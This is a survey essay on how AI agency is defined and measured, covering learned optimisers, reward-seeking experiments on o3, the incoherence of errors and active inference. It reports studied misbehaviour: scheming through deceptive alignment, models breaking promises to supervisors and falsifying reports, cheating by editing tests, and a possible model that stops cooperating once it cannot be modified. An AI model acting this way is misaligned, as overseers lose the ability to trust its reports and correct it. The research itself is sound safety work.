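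The same approach applies to human oversight. When a person can override an agent's actions, the agent's best policy generally depends on how the person does so. An agent that knew its supervisor blocked risky actions only on weekdays could save them for the weekend. Developers who want an agent to ignore such patterns have to design its training so that using them brings no advantage.

### When the experiments are impossible

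Few of the experiments this account requires are possible on a system already in use. A company can't, for instance, change how millions of people respond to what they read. The basic procedure could also require experiments in 5,120 different settings for just ten nodes with two possible values each, although Kenton and colleagues note that faster methods exist. They claim only that the procedure can identify agents in principle.

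They reply that researchers can carry out the interventions as thought experiments, as they themselves did with the recommender and the critic. This works well for a training process, because people know what it rewards and can work out what would change if the reward or the environment did. It works less well for a trained network, because often nobody knows how it would respond to a new situation.

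Their other reply is that experiments are easy to run in software. Developers can put a language model in a simulated workplace and change what its tools do or who checks its work. MacDermott and colleagues mention a model that adapts its answers to the user's political views, which it might do to please the user or to get a high reward. Testers could tell the model that someone with opposite views will score its answer. If it then sides with the scorer, it was probably not just trying to please the user.

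The model may behave differently if it detects the simulation, as with any other test. If it changes its answer only when the scorer changes, that is good evidence that it takes the scorer into account. An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring the score or may not have treated what the testers told it as true.

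## Agents as systems with goals represented inside them

The accounts so far judge a system by what it does, or by what it would do in other circumstances. Realists about goals look at how it produces that behaviour. For them, an agent has inner states that represent what it is trying to bring about, and it uses those states to choose its actions. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, calls approaches of this kind architectural and compares them to physiology, which studies the mechanism behind a capacity. Someone who takes the behavioural approach is more like a field biologist who can only watch a new species.

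Suppose one chess program looks ahead through possible moves, scores the resulting positions by how likely they are to lead to a win, and picks the best. Another is a table that lists the first program's move for every position. The two play identically, but a realist would say that only the first has winning as a goal, because only the first contains something that stands for winning and uses it to choose moves. A programmer could make the first program play to lose by reversing its scoring rule, but would have to rewrite the table line by line to get the same result.

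### Learned optimisers and inner alignment

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, gives the best-known realist definition in alignment. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside it. The chess engine is an optimiser because programmers wrote both its search procedure and the objective it uses to score moves.

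Training can also produce a network that itself searches for actions that serve some objective. Such a network is called a *learned optimiser*, or mesa-optimiser, and its objective may differ from the engineers'.

Suppose engineers train the delivery drone in a suburb where every customer marks the landing spot with a red mat, and reward it for reaching customers. Training might produce a planner that searches for routes to customers or one that searches for routes to red things, since both earn full reward in the suburb. In a city park, the second planner plots a course around the trees to a red picnic blanket and lands precisely on it. The engineers rewarded the right thing and the drone plans well, but it plans for the wrong objective, which is a failure of inner alignment.

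A drone that had only learned to descend whenever it saw red would make the same mistake, and real cases can be similarly ambiguous. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of an agent that learned to run right through a game level instead of collecting the coin it was rewarded for. The agent may have been planning a route to the right-hand end, or it may only have had a habit of moving right. The difference matters when something blocks the way, because a planner will look for a way around the obstacle, which could be a person trying to stop it.

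A learned optimiser with the wrong goal would be harder to detect if it understood its own training. If the drone's goal were to land on red things, but it could predict that engineers would retrain it for landing on blankets, its best plan would be to serve customers faithfully and keep a perfect record until training ended. Researchers call this *deceptive alignment*, and call the wider practice of hiding goals to pursue them later *scheming*.

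Hubinger and colleagues called their work speculative. Inner alignment in their sense is not a concern if learned optimisers are very unlikely to arise. If learned optimisers are likely but preventable, preventing them may be better than aligning them, since a system that does not optimise might not pursue its objective to a harmful extreme.

### Ngo's six traits

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that the utility, stance and optimiser accounts are all inadequate. Like Shah, he objects that almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. He argues that the intentional stance makes good predictions only if the observer already knows which goals a system is likely to have, which nobody knows for a new kind of neural network. He also thinks that neither the utility account nor the stance account allows for systems that try to achieve a goal but don't take the best actions.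 MacDermott's measure later addressed this last problem for behaviour, but only by assuming a particular pattern of mistakes.

Ngo thinks the optimiser account is right to look at a system's cognition, but he doubts that "explicitly represented" is clear enough. It is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. The definition also covers the training algorithm itself, which improves a network by small local steps, and so misses the difference between such a process and a person who plans. He proposes six traits instead, each a matter of degree:

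- *Self-awareness*: the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world.
- *Planning*: it considers a wide range of possible sequences of behaviour, including long ones.
- *Consequentialism*: it chooses between plans by the value of their outcomes.
- *Scale*: its choices take account of effects that are far away or far in the future.
- *Coherence*: it is internally unified behind the plan it judges best.
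- *Flexibility*: it changes its plans as circumstances change.

A thermostat has none of these traits, and a bacterium has at most a little flexibility. A chess engine plans and judges plans by their outcomes, but it isn't aware of itself, and its goals don't extend beyond the game. A language model on its own might describe the world in detail but leave itself out. A model running in an agent loop can have all six traits to some degree. A group can also have traits that its members lack. Ngo expects that a group is more likely to act as a single goal-directed agent if it was trained mainly to cooperate, and that competition between members during training would make it less coherent.

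The scale of an agent's goals matters most for power-seeking, because an agent with small goals has little use for vast resources. Developers cannot train a system on tasks that last a century, but it may still develop goals on that scale. Humans evolved in small groups, and some now try to influence the whole world for generations. Similarly, an agent rewarded for gathering resources in a small simulation might acquire the goal of gathering as many as possible. The content of the goal also matters, since, as Ngo points out, a highly agentic system whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek power.

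He also argues that a system acquires these traits only if training selects for them, so one trained only to answer questions could surpass every human expert without them. But he expects training in open-ended environments to favour systems that plan, and customers to pay for such systems. Developers have since moved in this direction by using reinforcement learning to train language models on tasks with many steps.

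### Butlin on learning what leads to what

Reinforcement learning is also central to Patrick Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022). Butlin starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which behaviour is action if it is caused by an inner state that indicates something about the environment, and if the system learned to respond to that state because of what it indicates. A bird that has learned to peck at red pellets meets both conditions, but a thermostat does not, because it has learned nothing.

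Butlin objects that AlexNet, a program from 2012 that labels photographs, meets the condition too. It learned to output "panda" when in a state that indicates pandas, but it has only a function, as a heart does, and isn't pursuing a goal. He thinks it lacks *instrumental* behaviour, which means producing an output because it helps the system do well later. AlexNet's output for one photograph has no effect on which photograph comes next, and its training could not have taught it to exploit such an effect.

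A system trained by reinforcement learning can learn this. One common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of the error

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number, usually slightly below 1, that discounts later rewards. Suppose a player can pick up either a key worth nothing or a coin worth 1 point, and the key opens a chest worth 10. Once the system has learned the value of opening the chest, picking up the key produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, if γ is 0.9 and the key's estimate is still zero. The estimate therefore rises towards 9, and the system learns to leave the coin and take the key. The same process suggests how an agent could come to pursue keys where there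 are few chests, since the learned value is attached to picking up the key.

On this account, training history matters more than the agent loop. A bare language model resembles AlexNet, because its training text fixes the right answer at each step and its predictions don't affect what text comes next. Connecting it to tools would not make it an agent, but reinforcement learning on long tasks could. A chess engine that learned by playing would be an agent, but one with entirely hand-written rules would not, even if both chose moves in the same way. This is a problem for anyone using the account to judge what a system will do next, because two identical networks pose the same danger even if their training histories differ.

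*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that reinforcement learners satisfy plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of their environment can reasonably be said to act for reasons. The system in the key example would not be in this second group, because it has learned that picking up keys is valuable but does not foresee the chest.

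### Goals that undermine one another

A system could represent several goals, plan well for each, and still achieve little. For example, a coding agent might have the goals of making its program run fast and use little memory. It might store results to avoid recomputing them, then delete them to free memory, then store them again. Each step is a sensible way to pursue one of the goals, but together they accomplish nothing.

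Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realists have overlooked the problem of incoherent goals because it doesn't arise for behavioural accounts. An observer who takes the intentional stance finds goals in a coherent pattern of behaviour, so without such a pattern there are no goals. Realists identify inner representations one by one, which doesn't guarantee that the representations fit together, so realists have to add coherence as a further condition.

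Shea's coherence condition is much looser than the axioms of expected utility. It can't be strict, because people are often incoherent. In his example, he wants both food and his friends' respect, so he doesn't gorge himself at a buffet. He doesn't need to assign exact numbers to the two, but he has to weigh them in a fairly stable way, or he will keep undoing what he has just done. An agent needs mechanisms that produce this stability, and Shea treats their sophistication as one measure of how much of an agent a system is. Systems that are better at planning need these mechanisms more, because they have more ways to undermine their own goals.

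Such mechanisms would stop the coding agent from wasting its time, but they would also help a system with a harmful goal pursue it steadily. In a group of models, a coordinator that settles conflicts between members could play the same role.

### Testing whether models side with their grader

A model trained by reinforcement learning would do well on almost every task if its goal were to get a high score from its grader, the process that scores its work. Højmark and colleagues call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) gives the example of a game-playing program that spun its boat in circles to collect points, which was reward hacking even though the program had no concept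 of a grader. A model that decides against faking a test result because the grader would notice is reward-seeking but not reward hacking.

If the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave identically. Telling a model in its prompt that the grader rewards something else may not distinguish the two, because the model may disbelieve the claim or recognise a test. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what the models believed by training them further on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. These documents described what the grader rewards but never showed an AI acting on that information.

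They also had to rule out the innocent explanation that a model may adopt the code style its grader likes because it infers that users like it too. So the documents gave two parties opposite preferences. One copy of a model learned that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. If both copies follow the grader, a wish to please users can't explain the difference between them. The other parties were OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law.

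The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader against each of the other parties. Preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to documents of any kind. The shift toward the grader was clear on short programming problems but mixed on two other sets of tasks.

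Another experiment tested honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then found it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In both columns, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The belief that the grader rewards finishing the task roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 for the late version. The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so learning that the grader rewards finishing the task changed little. Most of the difference came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. A second test,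 in which models could falsify regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern.

The method also gave sensible results on models whose training was known. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to cheat by editing the tests. On one of the style choices, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shifts were 15 and 2 points.

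The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) could not reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result is hard to interpret, because they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo may not seek reward, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Reinforcement learning can make a model side with its grader, but nobody has shown that it generally does.

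### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. A toy model in *Physics of RL* gives the same result, and in it reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

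A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose each round of training adds 1% to the weight of every strategy that would have scored well in it. A model starts with a habit suited to each environment and a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. Each habit has 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy. After 1,000 rounds in a single environment, the habit for that environment and the general strategy have grown equally, so the habit is still 1,000 times as heavy. If the 1,000 rounds are instead spread evenly over 100 environments, each habit grows in only ten rounds, by about 10%. The general strategy grows in every round, by a factor of about 21,000 in total, and ends up about 19 times as heavy as any one habit.

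The calculation applies equally to a general strategy of understanding what users want and doing it, as long as graders reward that. Variety favours general strategies, but it favours reward-seeking over helpfulness only if the two sometimes lead to different behaviour and the grader rewards the less helpful behaviour. Developers who notice such cases can correct the reward. They can't train away reward-seeking in cases where the grader is right, because a reward-seeking model scores perfectly in those cases.

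Even a model that consistently follows its grader may not want reward for its own sake. It might, for example, seek high scores to avoid being modified. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motivations close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible, and that their risks differ. A model that wanted reward itself might behave well as long as someone was scoring it, whereas one that wanted to avoid modification could stop cooperating once nobody was able to modify it.

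### Looking for the goal inside the network

Højmark's experiments show that a model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does, but they don't show where those beliefs are in the network. Some interpretability research, which studies networks' internal activity, comes closer to locating them. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored this activity in its model Claude Opus 4.8 during training. The company found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading.

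Anthropic studied a later model, Claude Fable 5, using probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a network's activity. The probes showed that the model represented environments where cheating was easy differently from those where cheating was harder. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

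This is good evidence that the representation of the grader influences what the model does, but weaker evidence of a goal. A student may study an examiner's tastes because she wants a high mark, or because she cares about the subject and needs to pass to continue. In both cases, forgetting the examiner's tastes would lower her mark. To find the goal, researchers would have to find out what the model uses its knowledge of the grader for, and a network may not store this in any one place.

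### Steady wrong goals or a hot mess

Scheming requires a system to hold on to a goal over a long series of actions. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail in this steady way or fail inconsistently. They gave models the same problem at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is how much its answers differ from one attempt to the next. A model that picks the same wrong option every time has only bias. A model's *incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

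The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, general knowledge, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Hard problems take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same problem. Longer attempts were still much more incoherent than shorter ones, although they were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions, but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones.

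They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate an optimiser by predicting each step of a program that moves towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks got closer to the lowest point, but bias shrank faster than variance as size increased, meaning that the networks learned the goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But they measure incoherence as the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a large one has 0.04 and 0.06. Incoherence rises from 25% to 60%, yet the large model has less of both kinds of error. A model can also have bias without having a goal,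 for example if it always misreads a question in the same way.

The most important limitation is the choice of tasks. Bias can come from a gap between what the model does and what its training rewarded, or from a gap between what training rewarded and what the developers wanted. Hägele and colleagues believe their tasks involved little bias of the second kind, and worry that it would dominate wherever developers specify the reward badly. Højmark's promise experiment was designed to create the second kind of gap, and the late version of o3 usually chose what the grader would reward. The two studies are compatible, because a model may fail erratically on a hard problem with a clear right answer and consistently when its grader rewards the wrong thing.

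### Alignment as finding and shaping inner goals

If agents have goals inside them, alignment means finding those goals and changing the wrong ones. Good behaviour is then only indirect evidence of an agent's goals, and can be misleading. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not warned of misalignment as severe as it later found. A reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal activity would help even if the model behaved perfectly in every test. It would also let developers check whether further training had changed the model's goals or only taught it what graders look for.

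The coherence of a system's inner goals affects which dangers take priority. A system that consistently pursues one hidden goal might scheme, so developers would look for deception and restrict what it could do if it turned against them. A system whose goals conflict or drift is less likely to carry out a long plot, but it might delete a database for no reason. Developers would guard against that with ordinary safety engineering, such as backups, limits on irreversible actions, and independent checks.

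Some of these remedies don't work against a wrong goal that stays constant. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance in proportion to their number but left bias unchanged. If eleven copies of the late o3 version all believed that the grader rewards finishing the task and voted independently on whether to keep the promise, the majority would vote to break it more than 99% of the time.

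## Agents as predictors that act: predictive processing and active inference

The next account treats goals as predictions and counts a system as an agent if it acts to make its predictions come true. It grew out of predictive processing, a theory of the brain whose best-known defenders are the philosophers Jakob Hohwy and Andy Clark. Hohwy meant the theory to cover "perception and action and everything mental in between".

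### Perception as guessing and correcting

According to predictive processing, the brain constantly guesses what is causing its sensations. It predicts what it should sense if the guess is right, compares this with what it does sense, and uses the error to improve the guess. The neuroscientists Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard proposed such a model for vision in 1999. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) explains that they arranged the guesses in layers, with each layer predicting the one below and the lowest predicting the image. For example, a guess that there is a table might predict an edge, and the edge might predict a row of dark pixels.

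An error should move a guess further when the signal is more reliable. Suppose the delivery drone estimates that it is 10 metres above the ground, and its altimeter reads 13. If the drone's estimate has a variance of 4 and the altimeter a variance of 1, the best new estimate closes 4/(4 + 1), or 80%, of the gap, which gives 12.4 metres. If a storm raises the altimeter's variance to 4, the drone should close only half the gap. Theorists call a signal's reliability its *precision* and define it as one divided by the variance.

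*The Overfitted Brain* (2020) notes that it is still unclear whether the cortex mainly works like this. Either way, the same mathematics can describe a machine.

### Variational free energy

Bayes's rule gives the ideal correction, but applying it exactly means adding up probabilities over every possible state of the world. A system with limited computing power can instead pick the best belief from a manageable set, by finding the one with the lowest *variational free energy*. In a simplified version of Levine's notation, this is

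F(q, x) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | x)) − log p(x)

x is the observation, z is the hidden state of the world, q is a candidate belief about z, and p(z | x) is the belief Bayes's rule would give. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one distribution approximates another and is zero only if they are identical. The quantity −log p(x) is the *surprise*, which is larger the less probable the observation is under the system's model. Since KL is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. The surprise is fixed once the observation has arrived, so lowering free energy means bringing q closer to p(z | x).

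This version shows why free energy is worth minimising, but a system can't calculate with it directly, because it contains the ideal belief that the system is looking for. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, give an equivalent version that avoids this:

F(q, x) = KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)) − E_q[log p(x | z)]

The KL term now measures how far the new belief has moved from p(z), the belief before the observation. The other term measures how poorly each possible state explains the observation, averaged using the probabilities in the new belief.

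The drone in the earlier example assigned equal probability to being over a road or a garden, and then received a grey image. Its world model gives such an image a probability of 90% over a road and 10% over a garden. The table compares three beliefs the drone could adopt, using natural logarithms.

| Belief that it is over a road | Change from earlier belief | Failure to explain the image | Free energy |
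|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.082 | 0.765 | 0.847 |
| 90% | 0.368 | 0.325 | 0.693 |
| 99% | 0.637 | 0.127 | 0.764 |

Free energy is lowest at a belief of 90%, which is also what Bayes's rule gives. At that point, free energy equals the surprise, −ln 0.5. A belief of 99% would explain the image better, but it would move further from the earlier belief than one grey image justifies.

### Goals as predictions

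If a prediction doesn't match what a system observes, the system can change the prediction or change the world. Active inference, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, treats action as a way of changing the world to fit a prediction. Levine's example is a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C, finds cold surprising, and so puts on a coat. In Clark's account, a person who wants a glass of water predicts that they are drinking it, then drinks to remove the error.

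It is not obvious why a thirsty person would get a drink. *The Dark Room Problem* (Sun and Firestone, 2020) points out that she could remove the same prediction error by predicting that she will stay thirsty. Evolution may have made some predictions impossible to revise, but people do forgo water when they are fasting or on hunger strike.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark reply in *Controlled Optimism* that there is no essential difference between a desire and a prediction. A prediction that the brain holds with high precision resists contrary evidence and drives action, as a goal does, while one held with low precision gives way, as a belief does. In a hunger striker, political expectations temporarily have more precision than bodily ones.

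People who design artificial agents usually give the agent one model of what will happen and a separate *goal distribution*, g, which assigns high probability to the observations the agent prefers. Millidge and colleagues recommend this separation because an agent whose only model was biased towards the observations it preferred would struggle to predict anything accurately.

### Expected free energy

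An active-inference agent chooses the policy with the lowest *expected free energy*. In Levine's form, the score of a policy π is

𝓕(π) = Σₜ E[−log g(xₜ)] − Σₜ I(zₜ; xₜ)

The sums run over future time steps t. E[−log g(xₜ)] is the expected surprise of the agent's observations, measured against its goals instead of its predictions. I(zₜ; xₜ) is the information the agent expects to gain about the hidden state of the world from its observation.

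Suppose an animal is choosing where to spend the next hour, and its goal distribution is 0.9 warm and 0.1 cold. Being warm then has a surprise of −ln 0.9, or 0.105, and being cold has a surprise of −ln 0.1, or 2.303. Under policy A, the animal stays in a den that is warm 80% of the time, at random, and learns nothing. Under policy B, it enters a cave that is equally likely to be always warm or always cold, and learns which.

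| Policy | Expected surprise | Expected information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: stay in the den | 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.545 | 0 | 0.545 |
| B: enter the cave | 0.5 × 0.105 + 0.5 × 2.303 = 1.204 | ln 2 = 0.693 | 0.511 |

The active-inference agent picks the cave because the cave has the lower score. A utility maximiser that looks only one step ahead picks the den, which is more likely to be warm.

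A utility maximiser that looks further ahead may also pick the cave. Exploring it lowers the chance of warmth by 30 percentage points in the first hour. In each later hour, knowing about the cave raises the chance by an average of 10 points, because half the time the animal has found a place that is always warm. Exploring therefore increases the expected number of warm hours if more than three hours remain afterwards. The active-inference agent enters the cave even in its last hour, when it can no longer use what it learns.

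### How far this differs from maximising utility

The goal half of the formula restates expected utility. If we set u(x) = log g(x), minimising expected surprise is the same as maximising expected utility. We can also turn utilities into probabilities by taking the exponential of each utility and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The drone's utilities of 1 for a hot pizza, 0.7 for a cold one and 0 for a lost one become probabilities of about 0.47, 0.35 and 0.17, which represent the same preferences.

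The information half makes an active-inference agent value information directly, whereas a utility maximiser values it only for its later use. As Levine notes, this is a substitute for planning many steps ahead that takes less computation. In *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, Wei (2024) considers an agent that plans as if it would learn nothing on the way. He proves that rewarding this agent for information lowers the worst-case bound on how far it falls short of the ideal utility maximiser. But his proof makes strong assumptions, including that every action brings at least 2 units of information, nearly three times what the cave offers.

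Because goals and information share a single scale, the strength of the goals matters too. If the animal's goal distribution were 0.95 warm and 0.05 cold, the den would score 0.640 and the cave 0.830, so it would stay in the den. A utility maximiser, by contrast, makes the same choices if every utility is doubled. Wei warns that an agent with weaker preferences may be "distracted" by information. In the limit of ever stronger preferences, the distraction disappears, and *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) shows that minimising expected free energy then also maximises expected reward.

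Short of that limit, the agent can make choices that it wouldn't make if it simply wanted warmth. Suppose the animal, with its original goals, can enter a cave it knows is warm or one it thinks is 90% likely to be warm. The known cave scores 0.105. The uncertain cave has an expected surprise of 0.325 but also offers 0.325 of information, so it scores zero. The animal chooses the uncertain cave because a lower score is better. When observations fully reveal the state of the world, the agent tries to match its goal distribution, which includes being cold a tenth of the time.

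The choice also depends on which variables are hidden states in the model. In the example, the den's changing warmth was noise. If the current air temperature is a hidden state instead, the animal learns it by feeling warm or cold, so staying in the den provides 0.500 of information. The den's score then falls to 0.044, and the animal stays there, even though the den and the cave are the same as before.

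These results would be easier to accept if the information term followed from something more basic. Friston and his colleagues have argued that a system that minimises free energy now must also expect to minimise it in the future, and that this leads to expected free energy. Millidge and colleagues dispute the last step because they find that the natural extension of free energy to future observations penalises information instead of rewarding it. Subtracting the expected information from this extension recovers expected free energy, but then the drive to explore is added by hand rather than derived. They suggest deriving a similar drive from the divergence between an agent's predictions and its preferences.

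In *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024) start from assumptions about physics, including that an agent responds deterministically to its environment. They show that any reinforcement learning agent that satisfies these assumptions behaves like an active-inference agent with some implicit predictions and preferences. This makes the framework useful for comparing designs, but unless we fix the predictions and preferences beforehand, it is as uninformative as the claim that any behaviour maximises some utility function.

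### The six cases

A thermostat acts to remove the difference between its reading and the set temperature, so it is an agent if correcting errors by acting is enough for agency. It does not compare policies or seek information, so it fails the stricter test of minimising expected free energy. Researchers have modelled the bacterium *E. coli*'s steering by chemical signals as active inference, but reproducing its behaviour in a model doesn't show that the bacterium contains a goal distribution.

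A chess engine fits only the goal half of the formula for expected free energy. A player that minimised the whole formula would place some value on moves whose reply it couldn't foresee, which an ordinary engine doesn't do. A bare language model makes predictions but does nothing to make them come true.

In an agent loop, a model often reads files before it edits them. A utility maximiser that planned several steps ahead would do the same, so this behaviour is not evidence of a separate drive for information. A better test would offer the model information that could not help with its task and see whether it gave anything up to get it. A group of models could count as one agent if its members shared a goal distribution and exchanged what they learned.

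### The dark room

If avoiding surprise were all that mattered to us, we could sit in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens. People find this unbearable after a while, and the problem of explaining why is called the dark room problem. Pointing to hunger doesn't solve it, because a person in the room can predict that she will get hungrier and then die.

The standard reply is that surprise depends on what the agent expects. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* distinguishes how unpredictable a situation is in itself from how surprising it is given the agent's model. Most animals are born expecting food and water, so starving in a dark room would surprise them greatly. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* remarks that a bat might expect to spend long periods in the dark.

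Sun and Firestone accept that this explains why people leave the room, but they think it explains too much. If we leave because we predict that we won't linger in dark rooms, then we also dance because we predict that we won't stay still, and no behaviour could count against the theory. They compare it to the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky objected that such claims are either false or empty.

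In their reply, Van de Cruys and colleagues say that the brain's predictions have to be optimistic. An animal expects adequate blood sugar even in a famine, and this makes it look for food. They also argue that the theory is testable because, once we specify an organism's body, surroundings and initial expectations, everything else it does has to follow from minimising long-term prediction error.

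Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, answer that what counts as optimistic depends on what someone wants. One person looks forward to a feast with friends, while an ascetic would rather spend the day meditating alone. They also imagine a room where a drip and a thermostat keep every bodily function in its expected range, and doubt that anyone would stay there either.

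Their most telling example is pessimism. Someone who predicts that she will drink too much tonight may bring less cash and ask her friends to watch her. If predictions drove action, she should instead drink more, and her friends should encourage her so that their own predictions come true.

In *Curious Inferences*, Seth, Millidge and colleagues argue instead that an agent leaves the dark room because learning about the world now will reduce its errors later. They say this drive arises naturally from the mathematics, though three of the four also wrote *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, which shows how much the result depends on the starting formula. Sun and Firestone object that "later" could mean a day or a lifetime. They add that people reread poems they know by heart, and that a dying patient may take a long-planned trip that will never improve her predictions.

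These objections seriously weaken the theory that people have predictions and no separate desires. An agent with a separate goal distribution avoids most of them. It can use its world model to predict that it will drink too much, give that outcome a low probability in its goal distribution, and act to prevent it. But the goal distribution then serves as the agent's desires, and the theory no longer explains why the agent wants what it wants. This is a serious shortcoming in a theory of the human mind, but it matters less to an engineer, since someone has to choose an artificial agent's goals anyway.

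### Grading agency by empowerment

*Active Inference* (Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues, 2026) uses this framework to define and grade agency in AI systems. It defines an agent as a system that acts on its own beliefs and desires, whose actions follow rationally from its world model, and whose actions an observer can explain by tracing them to those beliefs and desires. An active-inference agent meets these conditions because its beliefs and preferences are explicit probabilities. A large neural network that nobody can interpret may fail the third condition. This makes the third condition a poor one for anyone worried about dangerous agents, since a system can pursue a goal whether or not we can explain how.

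To grade agency, Wilson and colleagues measure *empowerment*, the amount of control that an agent's actions give it over what it will observe next:

empowerment = max over p(a) of I(A; O)

I(A; O) is the information that the agent's action A carries about its next observation O, and the maximum is taken over all the probability distributions the agent could use to choose A. If the agent has three actions and each reliably leads to a different observation, empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.585 bits. If every action leads to the same observation, empowerment is zero.

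The test is a T-shaped maze with cheese at one end of the crossbar and an electric shock at the other. The two arrangements are equally likely. The agent can go left, go right, or go down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. Once it goes left or right, it is stuck there. An active-inference agent that plans only one step ahead still goes to the cue first, because the cue offers 1 bit of information.

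| Situation | Empowerment | Grade of agency |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck at the left or right end | 0 bits | Low |
| At the start | 1 bit | Intermediate |
| After seeing the cue | 1.585 bits | High |

At the start, left and right count as a single option, because each leads to cheese or a shock with equal probability. After the agent sees the cue, all three actions have different, predictable results. Wilson and colleagues conclude that seeking information increases an agent's control even though nobody gave it control as a goal. This is a small example of the pattern behind worries about power-seeking.

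A basic problem with using empowerment to measure agency, though, is that it varies with the agent's situation, as the table shows for one agent in three situations. A prisoner in a locked cell has little empowerment, but she is no less an agent than she was before she was locked up. Empowerment also doesn't depend on having a goal, since an agent that saw the cue and then moved at random would have the same 1.585 bits available.

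Wilson and colleagues partly address this by distinguishing *potential* empowerment, which covers everything an agent could do, from *actual* empowerment, which covers only what it would do given its preferences. Potential empowerment therefore ignores the agent's goals, while actual empowerment gives the most single-minded agent the lowest possible score. For example, an agent that loves cheese always goes to the cue and then to the cheese, so its actual empowerment is always zero.

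The result also depends on what counts as an observation. In a standard software version of the maze, observations include the agent's position, so going left and going right lead to different observations, and empowerment is at its maximum before the agent has learned anything. Wilson and colleagues suggest counting only the observations that the agent has preferences about.

They also argue that physical constraints are enough to govern agents with no empowerment, but that highly empowered agents need controls that work through their preferences. The maze doesn't test this, and a physical constraint itself lowers empowerment. If an AI agent has too much control over a company's servers, taking away its passwords may work better than trying to change its preferences.

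### Distance from an ideal agent

Kapelko (2026), in *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments*, applies similar ideas to the detection of learned optimisers. He defines an ideal agent's objective as a weighted sum of curiosity, empowerment and a third term for whatever other goals the system has picked up:

A = α·L_curiosity + β·L_empowerment + γ·L_mesa

Kapelko measures how agentic a system is by converting its objective and the ideal objective into reward functions, putting both into a standard form so that reward functions that favour the same behaviour look alike, and calculating the distance between them. A part of a network whose objective was close to the ideal would be suspected of being a learned optimiser.

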